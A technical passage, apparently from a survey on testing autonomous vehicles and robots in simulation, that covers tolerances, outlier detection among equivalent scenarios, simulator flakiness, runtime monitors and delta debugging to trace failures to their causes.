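Comparisons between groups are more informative, because the percentiles do not determine which pairs exceed the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.2 metres, 56% of the follow-up cases that violated a relation also failed the task, compared with 37% of the cases that did not violate one. The gap is also about 20 percentage points at the other two tolerances. Violations are related to real failures, but not closely enough to replace the task check. The doubt about the negation cases applies here too.

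Testers can also choose a tolerance to suit the purpose of the test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) uses 1 centimetre for simulated cars and pedestrians at a junction. A tolerance of 1 metre would be too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag meaningless differences in computation. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades changes as minor, small, moderate or large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. Experts who know the application set the boundaries between grades.

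A tighter tolerance misses fewer faults but flags more correct programs, and no choice of tolerance avoids this trade-off. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) sets it out formally. It helps to choose the tolerance before seeing which violations it will remove. The drone study, which raised its limit from 3 to 10 seconds, did not do this.

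### Repeating an unchanged scenario

A tester can estimate how much of a difference is random by running the same scenario several times. Twenty runs give 190 pairs to compare. If 95% of those pairs are less than 0.12 metres apart, a tolerance of 0.12 metres would flag only about 5% of pairs when nothing has changed. If 77% of the altered pairs exceed that tolerance, the alterations clearly matter. But if unchanged runs are typically 0.2 metres apart, a synonym that moves the path by 0.2 metres may have had no effect.

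Spieker and colleagues build this baseline into their test. Their pedestrian-prediction model, YNet, produces a set of 20 possible paths per run, and they run it eight times on each unchanged input. They compare two sets by matching each path in one with a path in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. The mean and standard deviation of the distances between the eight sets form the baseline. A follow-up counts as a violation if its distance from a source set differs from the baseline at the 5% significance level.

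For predictions 4.8 seconds ahead, mirroring the scene produced violations in about 61% of comparisons, and changing the image scale did so in 71%. For predictions 30 seconds ahead, the rates were 34% and 44%. These figures are more informative than the 77% for the robot arms because the threshold was set without using the follow-up results.

Valle and colleagues did not have such a baseline. They describe δ as an allowance for random variation but report no repeated runs from which to estimate it. Their running times confirm that each case ran once. Multiplying each model's average time per test by its number of source and follow-up cases, then adding up the five results, gives 219,168 seconds, which is exactly the total they report.

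They did set up the scenes with a fixed random seed, a number that makes a program draw the same "random" values every time. This puts the objects in the same places but does not necessarily control randomness inside the model. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which evaluated GR00T-N1.5, fixed both the seeds and the noise from which the model generates its movements.

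It is hard to guess how large the baseline would have been. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found no variation between repeated runs in some robot simulators and measurable variation in others. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) re-ran a published model with its official seeds, and the scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%. The paper names the simulator as the suspected cause. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) repeated its own robot evaluation and found that its main rates moved by less than 3 percentage points. For one model, however, the difference between two of those rates shrank from 7 points to 3. Small differences between the five relations may change just as much if the tests are repeated.

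Valle and colleagues could have checked this by running each source case once more, which would have added about 10 hours to the 61 hours of computing and provided 1,864 distances between identical scenarios.

One repetition per case would show typical variation but could miss rare events. In a preliminary test for the study that used the 1-centimetre tolerance, 997 of 1,000 repeated simulations were practically identical, while the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, 100 runs would have only a 26% chance of including such a deviation.

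A baseline also does not show which differences matter. If a robot repeats its movements to within a millimetre, a 3-millimetre change is probably real but almost certainly harmless. The tester therefore needs to know both the random variation and a practical limit, such as the clearance the robot must keep. If the random variation is larger than the practical limit, no tolerance will work for a single pair of runs, so the tester has to run each variant several times.

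## Finding the majority behaviour and its outliers

After running a family of scenarios, the tester has a path for each run and a way to measure the distance between any two paths. The next step is to identify the normal behaviour and the runs that depart from it.

### From distances to a majority

Suppose a drone flies the same scenario at six headings, and the tester returns all six paths to the source coordinates. These made-up figures are the distances between the paths in metres:

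| Heading | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| 60° | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 120° | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 180° | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| 240° | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| 300° | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.9 |

Clustering can find the majority by sorting similar runs into groups. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, five flights form one group and the flight at 180° is alone. The tester should require every pair in a group to be within the tolerance. If each path only had to be within the tolerance of one other member, ten paths spaced 0.4 metres apart would form a single group, even though the first and last are 3.6 metres apart.

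Another way is to choose the medoid, the run with the smallest total distance to the others. Here it is the flight at 120°. The medoid is always a path that the drone flew, whereas averaging a path to the left of a tree with one to the right may give a path through the tree.

The tester can then score each run by its distance d from the medoid. The five distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.9 metres, with a median of 0.2. Their differences from this median are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 3.7, and the median of those differences, 0.1, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). A common score is:

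score = 0.6745 × (d − median) / MAD

When the data follow a bell curve, the constant 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. The flight at 180° scores about 25, far above a common cutoff of 3.5.

The ordinary method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would miss this flight. The outlier raises the mean to 0.9 metres and the standard deviation to about 1.7, so it is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. No value in a set of five can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. A single outlier barely affects the median or the MAD.

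Scores based on the MAD are unreliable when runs are nearly identical. If the MAD is a thousandth of a millimetre, a harmless difference of 1 millimetre scores in the hundreds. If more than half the distances are equal, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. The tester should therefore flag a run only if its distance from the medoid also exceeds the tolerance.

### Two groups and no majority

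Suppose the drone flies at 36 headings and passes an obstacle on the left at 19 of them and on the right at 17. The medoid comes from the larger group, so the score flags all 17 flights in the other. It makes little sense to treat nearly half of the flights as abnormal, even though the other 19 are a majority.

The tester can avoid this by deciding in advance what share of the headings a group must contain to count as the majority, such as 80%. The exact figure is a matter of judgement. If no group is large enough, the tester has found two normal behaviours and should ask what separates them.

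If the drone passes on both sides in repeated runs at the same heading, the choice is probably random. If it always passes on the left at headings from 0° to 180° and always on the right at the rest, something in the software or the simulator depends on the heading. That deserves investigation even if both routes are safe. The tester can also look for outliers within each group, such as a flight on the left that comes much closer to the obstacle than the other 18.

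### A rare crash or a bad heading

Crashes need a different calculation because a run either crashes or does not. Suppose the drone flies at 36 headings, spaced 10 degrees apart, and crashes in 2% of flights regardless of heading. With one flight per heading, the chance of at least one crash that a tester could wrongly attribute to the heading is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%.

With five flights per heading, there are 180 flights, and the tester should expect three or four crashes. These will usually be at different headings. If p is the crash rate, the probability of three or more crashes in five flights at one given heading is:

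10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.02, this is about 0.00008. But the tester did not choose the heading in advance and would have been just as interested in three crashes at any other heading. Multiplying by 36 gives an upper limit of about 0.003 for the chance that this happens at at least one heading. Three crashes at one heading are therefore strong evidence that the drone is less safe there. Two crashes are much weaker evidence, because random crashes alone would produce at least one heading with two crashes in about 13% of experiments.

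The calculation assumes that the flights at each heading are independent, so that one crash makes the next no more likely. This can easily be false. If the tester runs all five flights at 70° in a row while another program slows the computer down, one cause may produce all the crashes. If the five flights use the same random seed, they may be copies of a single flight. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes a similar distinction between tests that vary at random, with stable probabilities, and tests whose results depend on the state that earlier runs left behind. Its remedy for the latter is to start every run from exactly the same state. Running the headings in random order, with a different seed each time, also helps. (Multiplying by 36 is valid even if the headings are not independent of one another.)

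The result also depends on the 2% rate, which the tester has to estimate from repeated flights of the unchanged scenario or from the other headings. If the true rate is 5%, the upper limit rises from 0.003 to about 0.04.

Five flights are too few to find moderately bad headings reliably. If the drone crashes 30% of the time at one heading, which is 15 times the normal rate, it has only a 16% chance of crashing three or more times in five flights. A better plan is to fly another 20 times at every heading with at least one crash, and to count only the new flights. The chance of four or more crashes in 20 flights is about 0.06% at the normal rate and 89% at a rate of 30%. Only three or four headings would need this second round because of random crashes, adding about 70 flights.

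Repeating runs in a detailed simulator is slow. The CARLA driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, 180 runs would take 39 hours on one computer.

### How much simulated runs vary

These calculations would be unnecessary if simulators always repeated a run exactly. Many don't, even when nothing is supposed to be random.

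*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* measured how much positions varied between repeated runs in CARLA, without any self-driving software. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints at a junction, and the researchers ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times. When only pedestrians were involved, their positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. When a car hit a pedestrian, the largest deviation was 59 centimetres.

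Collisions and a heavily loaded computer caused most of the variation. In one scenario, a car not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later. The researchers could keep all deviations within 1 centimetre by ignoring everything after a collision and keeping processor load at or below about 75%. A tester who runs several copies of a simulator at once to save time may therefore create some of the outliers.

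Adding driving software makes the variation matter more, because the software reacts to each small difference. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Depending on the combination, between 1% and 74% of tests were "hard flaky", meaning that they passed in some runs and failed in others. In one CARLA test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another. In a different test, the car drove normally in one run but left the road and crashed into a building in another.

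The lowest rate came from a set-up that tested only whether the car stayed in its lane. Amini and colleagues note that some earlier researchers discarded flaky tests to avoid inaccurate results. A tester looking for faults would lose evidence by doing this, because a car that hits a bicycle in one run out of ten may have a real problem.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times with the driving system TransFuser++. They treated two runs as the same behaviour if the car broke each safety rule the same number of times. By this definition, 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of those showed three or more behaviours. One scenario, in which another car cuts in from the side, had six outcomes in ten runs. The other car was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind when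 it changed lanes.

Ten runs can also miss flakiness. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten, so the true share of flaky scenarios is probably higher than 43.6%.

In a second simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, which shows that a high level of flakiness is not inevitable. This does not prove that MetaDrive is the better simulator, because the scenarios were simpler and a different program drove the car.

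Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for the first moment at which two runs differed. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, this was within the first three observations the driving system received, which suggests that the variation usually begins while the simulator is setting up the scene. If a tester compares two headings and the runs already differ before the car has moved, a later difference in driving may have nothing to do with the heading.

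Flakiness this common can produce apparent outliers by chance in the 36-heading experiment. If a car crashes in 30% of runs at every heading, about six of the 36 headings will have three or more crashes in five runs. The tester needs to know the normal failure rate for that scenario, because the simulator's typical rate could be far too low. Flaky failures also make it harder to reduce a failing test to the parts that cause the failure, a problem that *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses.

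### Relations between random outputs

A relation that requires two runs to agree is wrong for behaviour that is partly random. In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random output. It applies the relation to the distribution of outputs, meaning how often each result occurs, instead of to single outputs.

The tester runs the source case and the follow-up case many times each, then uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of results fit the relation. For example, suppose a drone crashes in 1 of 20 flights in the source scenario and in 8 of 20 after a rotation. If the rotation had no effect, the nine crashes would be divided at random between the two sets. At least eight would then fall in the rotated set only about 1% of the time, so the tester can reasonably report a violation.

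The same method works for times and distances, but the tester has to choose whether to compare averages or whole distributions. A drone that always takes 60 seconds has the same average as one that takes 30 seconds half the time and 90 seconds otherwise, so a test of the averages would miss a difference that a test of the whole distribution would find. Spieker and colleagues ran a test of this general kind when they compared predicted pedestrian paths, using repeated runs as a baseline.

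Comparing only two scenarios takes many runs of each. If a drone crashes in none of five source flights and three of five rotated ones, chance alone would put all three crashes in the rotated set one time in twelve, so the result is not convincing. Testing the whole 36-heading family made three crashes in five flights strong evidence, because the other 175 flights helped establish the normal crash rate.

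### Requiring several simulators to agree

Repeating a run in one simulator cannot reveal an error that the simulator produces every time. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tried to filter out such errors with MultiSim, which runs each test in two simulators.

The MultiSim study tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. In each simulator, a road counted as a failure if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. MultiSim reported a failure only if it occurred in both simulators, so it required unanimity rather than a majority. When searching for difficult roads, it also favoured those on which the two simulators gave similar results.

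The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator. They called a failure valid only if the car failed all five times. For comparison, they tested each simulator by itself and checked its failures in the other two. They also tried an older method that searches with two simulators separately and combines the results afterwards.

On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for the older method and 47% for single simulators. But the rate varied widely with the pair of simulators and the network being tested, so a tester would have trouble knowing in advance which pair to use. Combining the BeamNG and Donkey simulators gave 99% for one network but only about 25% for another, where combining BeamNG and Udacity gave 80%.

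Part of MultiSim's advantage over a single simulator comes from how valid failures were defined. They had to occur in all three simulators, and MultiSim had already discarded failures that did not occur in both of the simulators it searched with. For one network, a search with Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, along with many more invalid ones. MultiSim's main benefit is that testers waste less time on failures that only one simulator produces.

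Simulators can agree on a failure that would not happen on a real road, or disagree on one that would. BeamNG models how a car's body deforms, while the other two treat it as rigid. If a failure depends on a physical effect that only one simulator includes, requiring all three to agree will discard it.

### When the majority is wrong

All these methods can show that the behaviour at a heading is unusual, but they cannot show that it is wrong, because the outlier is sometimes the only correct run.

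Suppose a drone clips a wall at 30 of 36 headings and passes safely at the other six. The collisions are the majority, so the medoid is one of them and the score flags the six safe flights. If the drone clips the wall at all 36 headings, the score flags nothing.

The idea that a majority is probably right depends on errors being independent. If three people each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently of one another, two of them will be wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. Engineers have used this reasoning to justify having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote.

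John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program. The individual versions were very reliable, and six never failed. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this should have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

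Some of the programmers made the same mistake, for example by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision that the specification required. People find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their errors tend to coincide. The same problem can arise when testers compare several compilers and treat the majority output as correct.

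Voting among equivalent scenarios is weaker still, because every run uses the same program, whereas Knight and Leveson's versions had different authors. If a drone's software underestimates the width of every obstacle by half a metre, it will do so at all 36 headings, and 36 votes will provide no more information about that error than one. Rotated scenarios can reveal only faults whose effects vary with the heading, and any random failures that occur during the runs.

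However, testers don't need to treat the majority as correct. An outlier shows that something other than the task affected the behaviour, which is a good reason to investigate, whichever run turns out to be wrong. In the example with the wall, a tester who examined the six unusual flights would soon discover that they were the safe ones, and could compare them with the other 30 to help find the fault.

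To catch shared faults, the tester can add absolute safety checks, which test each run on its own. For example, the drone must not hit anything, must stay at least a metre from walls and must arrive within five minutes. The first check would catch the drone that clips the wall at every heading.

This reply is sound, but both methods miss some faults. The car that brakes for no reason can pass all of these checks, and if it brakes in every variant, it produces no outliers, however many variants the tester runs. Other relations may expose this fault. For instance, a tester could remove the parked cars beside the road and check that the car doesn't go even more slowly.

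### Warnings while driving

Investigating an outlier can take a tester days, but a car on the road has to respond within seconds, before a suspected fault can be confirmed. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses violations of metamorphic relations as a warning signal in this situation.

Their monitor, MarMot, works alongside a neural network that steers from camera images. It alters each image slightly and gives the altered copy to the same network. The second output never reaches the steering, and MarMot uses it only for comparison. In the mirror relation, the steering angle for the flipped image should be the opposite of the original angle, so the score is:

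u = |−(original angle) − (angle for the flipped image)|

If the network steers 10 degrees to the right on the original image and 7 degrees to the left on the flipped one, the score is 3 degrees. The other four relations darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, and require the steering to stay the same. MarMot combines the scores from the last ten images so that a single odd frame doesn't set off an alarm. It raises an alarm when the combined score is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal drives.

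The researchers tested this on a small rover that follows a taped track, and on recordings of a simulated car. Some recordings had an internal problem, a badly trained network, and others had an external one, such as fog, a bright light or a covered line. The table shows the share of failures that came with a warning, for MarMot's best relation and for the best rival monitor. The rover's two figures are for its two circuits.

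| Cause of the failure | MarMot's best relation | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, badly trained network | 100%, 100% | 53%, 33% |
| Rover, filters applied to the images | 35%, 65% | 31%, 37% |
| Rover, changes to the surroundings | 44%, 56% | 18%, 11% |
| Simulated car, badly trained network | 88% | 79% |
| Simulated car, weather or darkness | 54% | 100% |

MarMot was clearly better at detecting bad networks on the rover. This makes sense because the strongest rival in the simulator, a version of a monitor called SelfOracle, only checks whether an image differs from the training images, so it doesn't flag a bad network when the image is normal. For the same reason, the monitor did very well when the simulated weather was bad.

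Choosing the best relation after seeing the results makes MarMot look better than it would in use. The mirror relation was best in four of the five rows, but it caught only 43% of the failures from badly trained networks in the simulated car, while the contrast relation caught 88%. A developer would have to choose a relation before knowing which problem the car will face. The figures for changes to the surroundings also come from only nine recordings per circuit.

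False alarms are the bigger difficulty. On normal laps, the mirror relation raised none on one circuit and raised them on about 10% of laps on the other. With slightly faulty networks that still completed the lap, it raised alarms on 53% of laps on one circuit and 23% on the other. These alarms had a real cause, but a car that stopped at every one would often stop unnecessarily. *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems* makes the same point about monitors of this type, noting that a driving system is often uncertain but correct.

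The right threshold depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Slowing down slightly does little harm, so a developer could tolerate many false alarms, but an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

A warning also has to come early enough to act on. For badly trained networks on the rover, MarMot performed almost as well when Ayerdi and colleagues counted only alarms at least four seconds before the rover left the track. For external problems, its performance fell sharply when they required even one or two seconds of warning, because the rover often left the track soon after the problem began. Four of the five relations could process ten images per second on the rover's own computer. The noise relation took about 0.17 seconds per image, which the researchers attribute to an inefficient implementation.

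The detection results come from recorded drives, so the rover never slowed down or stopped in response to an alarm. They show that relation violations often precede a failure, but not how many failures a car could avoid by reacting to the violations.

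## Tracing an outlier to its cause

Suppose a drone flies past a wall at twelve headings. At eleven of them it stays about 3 metres from the wall, but at 150° it comes within half a metre. The drone's software may be at fault, but there are other possible explanations. The tester should rule these out first, because searching a complex system for a fault can take days:

1. Repeat the run, in case the deviation was random.
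2. Check that the variant really was equivalent.
3. Check the simulator and the test code.
4. Check that the relation applies to this scenario.
5. Look for a fault in the system.

An outlier can have other explanations besides the first one found. The shadow on the landing pad came from a mistake in the variant, but it also exposed a weakness in the drone's vision.

### Which run to investigate

The odd run is obvious here because the tester can compare all twelve flights by their clearance. It is less obvious when different relations connect the runs. One relation may require a car to drive no faster in rain than in dry weather, while another requires it to steer the same way behind a red car and a blue one. The tester then has only a list of which pairs of runs satisfied their relation and which violated it.

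Programmers face a similar problem when several tests fail and they want to know which part of the program is responsible. They score each part by how closely it is associated with the failures. *FLIMs* (2025) lists the Ochiai formula among the most common ways to do this for mutants, small deliberate changes to a program that help to locate a fault. The same formula can score runs:

score = v / √((v + w)(v + s))

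Here v is the number of violated pairs that include the run, w is the number of violated pairs that do not include it, and s is the number of satisfied pairs that include it.

Suppose a tester compares four runs in pairs. Every pair that contains run A violates the relation, and the other three pairs satisfy it.

| Run | Violated pairs with this run (v) | Violated pairs without it (w) | Satisfied pairs with it (s) | Score |
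|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |

FAILTIM, a 2025 method, uses scores of this kind to find the failing runs in violated groups. Its developers tried 30 "risk formulas" on nine programs.

Like the medoid, the score assumes that most runs are correct. If B, C and D all fly too close to the wall and A keeps a safe distance, A still scores 1. If A and B go wrong in the same way, the four pairs that mix a good run with a bad one violate the relation, and every run scores 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. The score is therefore only a guide to which run to examine first.

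### Repeating the run

The tester flies the drone again, perhaps 20 times at 150° and 20 times at a normal heading. If it comes too close to the wall in 19 flights at 150° and in none at the normal heading, chance is not a plausible explanation. If it comes too close once at each heading, the heading probably isn't the cause. Occasional near misses that could happen at any heading may still be worth investigating.

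Yousefizadeh and colleagues automated repeat runs in CoCoMagic, a tool that looks for differences between two versions of a driving system. If the violation in the first run exceeded a threshold, the tool ran the scenario twice more and used the median of the three results. This eliminated 53 of 412 alarms, or 13%.

The researchers count these as false alarms, but some may have been real. Suppose a car fails to slow down for a pedestrian in 30% of runs. After a first failure, the median of the three runs stays above the threshold only if the car fails at least once in the next two, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The tool would therefore discard about half of such alarms. Recording how often a dangerous failure occurs is better than taking a median.

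### Checking the variant

Alternatively, the scene at 150° may have differed from the others in a way the tester did not intend. Checking the test program's instructions cannot rule this out, because the simulator may have adjusted them, for example by moving an object that overlapped the ground. The tester should log the positions, wind and start times that the simulator actually used, convert them back to the source coordinates and compare them with those of a normal flight.

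This finds differences only in what the tester thought to log. A tester who forgot to rotate the sun could easily leave it out of the log too. Comparing the first camera images from the two flights is a useful extra check. They should look the same if everything has rotated together, so a misplaced shadow would be visible straight away.

If there is a difference, the tester corrects it and repeats the flights. If the drone then keeps its usual distance from the wall, the difference explains the outlier. If it still comes too close, something else caused the outlier.

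### Testing the simulator and the test code

To check the simulator's physics, the tester can switch off the drone's software and send the motors the same fixed commands at every heading. If the path at 150° still differs from the others after the tester converts all the paths back to the source coordinates, the drone's software cannot have caused the difference, because it was not running. If the paths agree, the physics is probably sound for those movements. The simulated cameras and laser scanner need separate checks.

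The comparison code is easier to test. The tester gives it a made-up path and an exact rotated copy, and the distance it computes between them should be zero, apart from rounding error. Rerunning the outlier scenario in a second simulator also helps, although both simulators can have the same error.

Flying without the software is a metamorphic test with the simulator as the system under test. *Scenario-Driven Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Driving Simulators* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for driving. It presents three general patterns from which testers can derive relations for a simulator, each with a matching pattern for changing the input. Testers then revise both the test cases and the relations until they can confirm an issue. The researchers tried this process in an industrial case study. Checking the simulator is worthwhile because simulators can have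 defects too, such as the four in CARLA mentioned earlier.

### Does the relation apply?

Even if the test ran perfectly, the relation may be wrong for some inputs. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding those inputs. A program generates random inputs, applies each relation and logs which inputs violate it. The tester checks a summary for obvious faults. If every input violates a relation, the method treats the relation as inapplicable to the function under test. If only some inputs do, an algorithm searches the log for conditions that accompany the violations.

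The researchers tried this on a calculator that adds, subtracts and multiplies, using 100 random pairs of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 9. One of their four relations required the result to increase when both numbers were multiplied by the same constant greater than 1. The violations followed a clear pattern:

| Operation | Inputs that violated the relation |
|---|---|
| Addition | a and b both 0 (1% of cases) |
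| Multiplication | a or b equal to 0 (11% of cases) |
| Subtraction | a less than or equal to b |

For example, 2 − 5 is −3, but doubling both numbers gives 4 − 10 = −6, which is smaller. (The paper's list of rules gives both outcomes for subtraction with a = b, but the relation must be violated there because the result is 0 before and after the change.) The rules the algorithm found had 100% confidence, meaning that every input that met a rule's condition had the same outcome.

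The calculator had no faults, so every violation came from an unsuitable relation. The experiment shows that the method can describe where a relation fails, but it does not test whether the method can distinguish an unsuitable relation from a fault.

A bug can also produce a rule as simple as those in the table. Suppose the calculator computed a + 2b instead of a + b. Swapping the two numbers would then change the result whenever they differed, and the algorithm would report that the swapping relation fails if a ≠ b. Someone has to work out whether correct software would violate the relation under the same condition. Swapping the numbers changes the result of a correct subtraction such as 2 − 5, but never that of a correct addition.

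The same reasoning works for vehicles. If a car drives faster at night only near schools, the cause may be a speed limit that applies only during school hours. To check this, the tester can give the simulated road a constant limit. If the car still drives faster at night, the school-hours limit is not the cause.

Sometimes the relation is suitable but the tolerance is too strict. Duque Torres (2025), in *Classifying, Constraining and Ranking Metamorphic Relations*, tested an industrial optimisation program with the relation that rotating its input by up to 15 degrees should not change its sum-of-squares error. The violations had no visible connection to the angle. Most improvements in the error were below 1%, and experts judged the deviations insignificant. Small, scattered differences like these are more likely to come from the numerical method than from a fault at a particular angle.

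In the drone's near miss, by contrast, the clearance differs by 2.5 metres at one heading, and a drone should not fly closer to a wall just because the whole scene has been rotated. If the earlier checks have found nothing, the system itself is the most likely cause.

### Narrowing the conditions

The simplest way to learn more about an outlier is to vary one parameter and keep everything else the same. The tester might fly the drone at every whole-degree heading from 120° to 180°. A deviation at a single heading would suggest a numerical problem such as division by zero, while a deviation across a 20-degree band would suggest a more gradual effect, such as light shining into the camera.

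Finding the edge of the band takes fewer flights. If the drone flies normally at 120° and too close at 150°, the tester tries 135°, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Five flights narrow the interval from 30 degrees to less than one. This assumes that the behaviour changes only once in the interval and is the same every time the drone flies a given heading. If the behaviour is partly random, the tester has to fly each heading several times.

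When a normal scenario and a bad one differ in several ways, the tester can swap elements between them one at a time, preferably in both directions. Suppose a drone misjudges a wall only when the sun is low and the wind is strong. Adding just one of these conditions to the normal scenario has no effect, so a tester who only added conditions would wrongly dismiss both. Removing either one from the bad scenario makes the problem disappear. If each condition were enough by itself, adding either one would cause the problem, but removing only one would not fix it.

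### Removing what does not matter

A scenario may contain dozens of objects that have nothing to do with the deviation. Delta debugging, introduced by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, removes them. A program divides the scenario into parts and tests smaller combinations. Whenever a smaller scenario still produces the deviation, the program continues with that one. If none does, it divides the scenario more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the deviation disappear.

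Suppose a scene has eight objects, and the drone flies too close to the wall only if objects 3 and 4 are both present. The program first keeps only objects 1 to 4, and the drone still comes too close. The drone flies normally with only 1 and 2, but comes too close with only 3 and 4. The program then tries 3 alone and 4 alone, and the drone flies normally both times, so five tests have narrowed the cause from eight objects to two.

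For an outlier, the tester wants to preserve the difference from the majority, and so flies each reduced scene at a normal heading as well as at 150°. If the drone comes within half a metre of the wall at both headings after an object is removed, the smaller scene is just harder and no longer helps to explain what is special about 150°.

### When the failure comes and goes

Ordinary delta debugging decides from a single run whether a smaller input still fails. If failures are partly random, it can discard the correct input because that input happened to pass once. In July 2026, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* presented three algorithms for such failures.

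All three algorithms shorten a test by starting it later. In the paper's example, a rover records 20 waypoints and has left its track by the 17th. The algorithm ignores the last three and restarts the rover at the 9th, with the position and heading it had there. The rover leaves the track again, so the algorithm tries the 13th waypoint and then the 15th. From the 15th the rover stays on the track, so the algorithm goes back one and selects the 14th.

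The basic algorithm runs each shortened test 30 times. Beforehand, it sorts the failures of the original test into groups with similar characteristics and, by default, selects the most common group. It accepts a shortened test only if two conditions hold:

- **Frequency:** the odds of the selected failure in the original test, divided by the odds in the shortened test, must be at most 1.68. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened test must fail in at least 12.
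- **Similarity:** a statistical test must find no significant difference between the measured characteristics of the old and new failures. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may miss differences when there are few failures.

The optimised algorithm saves time by shortening the test as long as single runs reproduce the failure. It does the 30 runs only when a single run does not reproduce the failure, or to confirm the final result, and returns to a longer test if it has shortened the test too much. The third algorithm also searches for convenient starting points, such as moments when all the lifts in a building are standing still.

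The researchers tried the algorithms on three systems whose randomness has different sources. Software from the lift manufacturer Orona uses a partly random search to assign lifts to passengers, and the tests covered full days of real traffic in two buildings. A Leo Rover followed simulated tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, and small delays in image processing and communication changed its path. The neural network GR00T N1.7 controlled simulated robots by generating their movements from random noise.

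The table shows results for the third algorithm with 30 runs per check. Each range covers the averages for the different tests.

| System | Reduction in the time needed to reach the failure | Runs of the shortened test that reproduced the failure | Time taken by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts (six tests) | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover (three circuits) | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
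| Robot arm (three long tasks) | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

The optimised algorithm was significantly faster than the basic one in two of the six lift tests, on one of the three circuits and in three of the five robot tasks. Searching for convenient starting points brought little consistent improvement. Using fewer runs per check was risky for the rover. With 10 runs per check, the shortened test for one circuit reproduced the failure only 56% of the time, compared with 100% with 30 runs.

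Surprisingly, shortened tests reproduced the failures more reliably than the originals did. The researchers suggest that random variation has more chances to change the outcome of a long run, which is plausible. But shortening a test can also remove the cause of the failure. Suppose the rover misjudges a bend, drifts to the edge of the track and then leaves it. A test that starts at the edge with the rover pointing outwards will fail almost every time, but it no longer includes the misjudgement that led the rover there.

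The robot-arm results raise a similar doubt. The algorithm shortened every test to the minimum length it allowed, 50 of the 720 permitted actions. An arm with so few actions may fail simply because it runs out of time.

Shortened tests are still much easier to inspect than a full day of lift traffic. In an earlier study by the same researchers, experienced engineers could infer likely causes from such tests. If a failure builds up gradually, though, the tester should compare the shortened test with the original run and check what happened just before the new starting point.

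### Finding the module

Recorded data can help locate the fault. The tester logs the inputs and outputs of every module during a normal flight and during the outlier, converts them back to the source coordinates, and looks for the first module whose inputs agree between the two flights but whose outputs differ. For example, the perception module may receive equivalent laser scans at both headings but place the wall 2.5 metres too far away at 150°. The planner then chooses a path that would be safe if the wall were where perception placed it.

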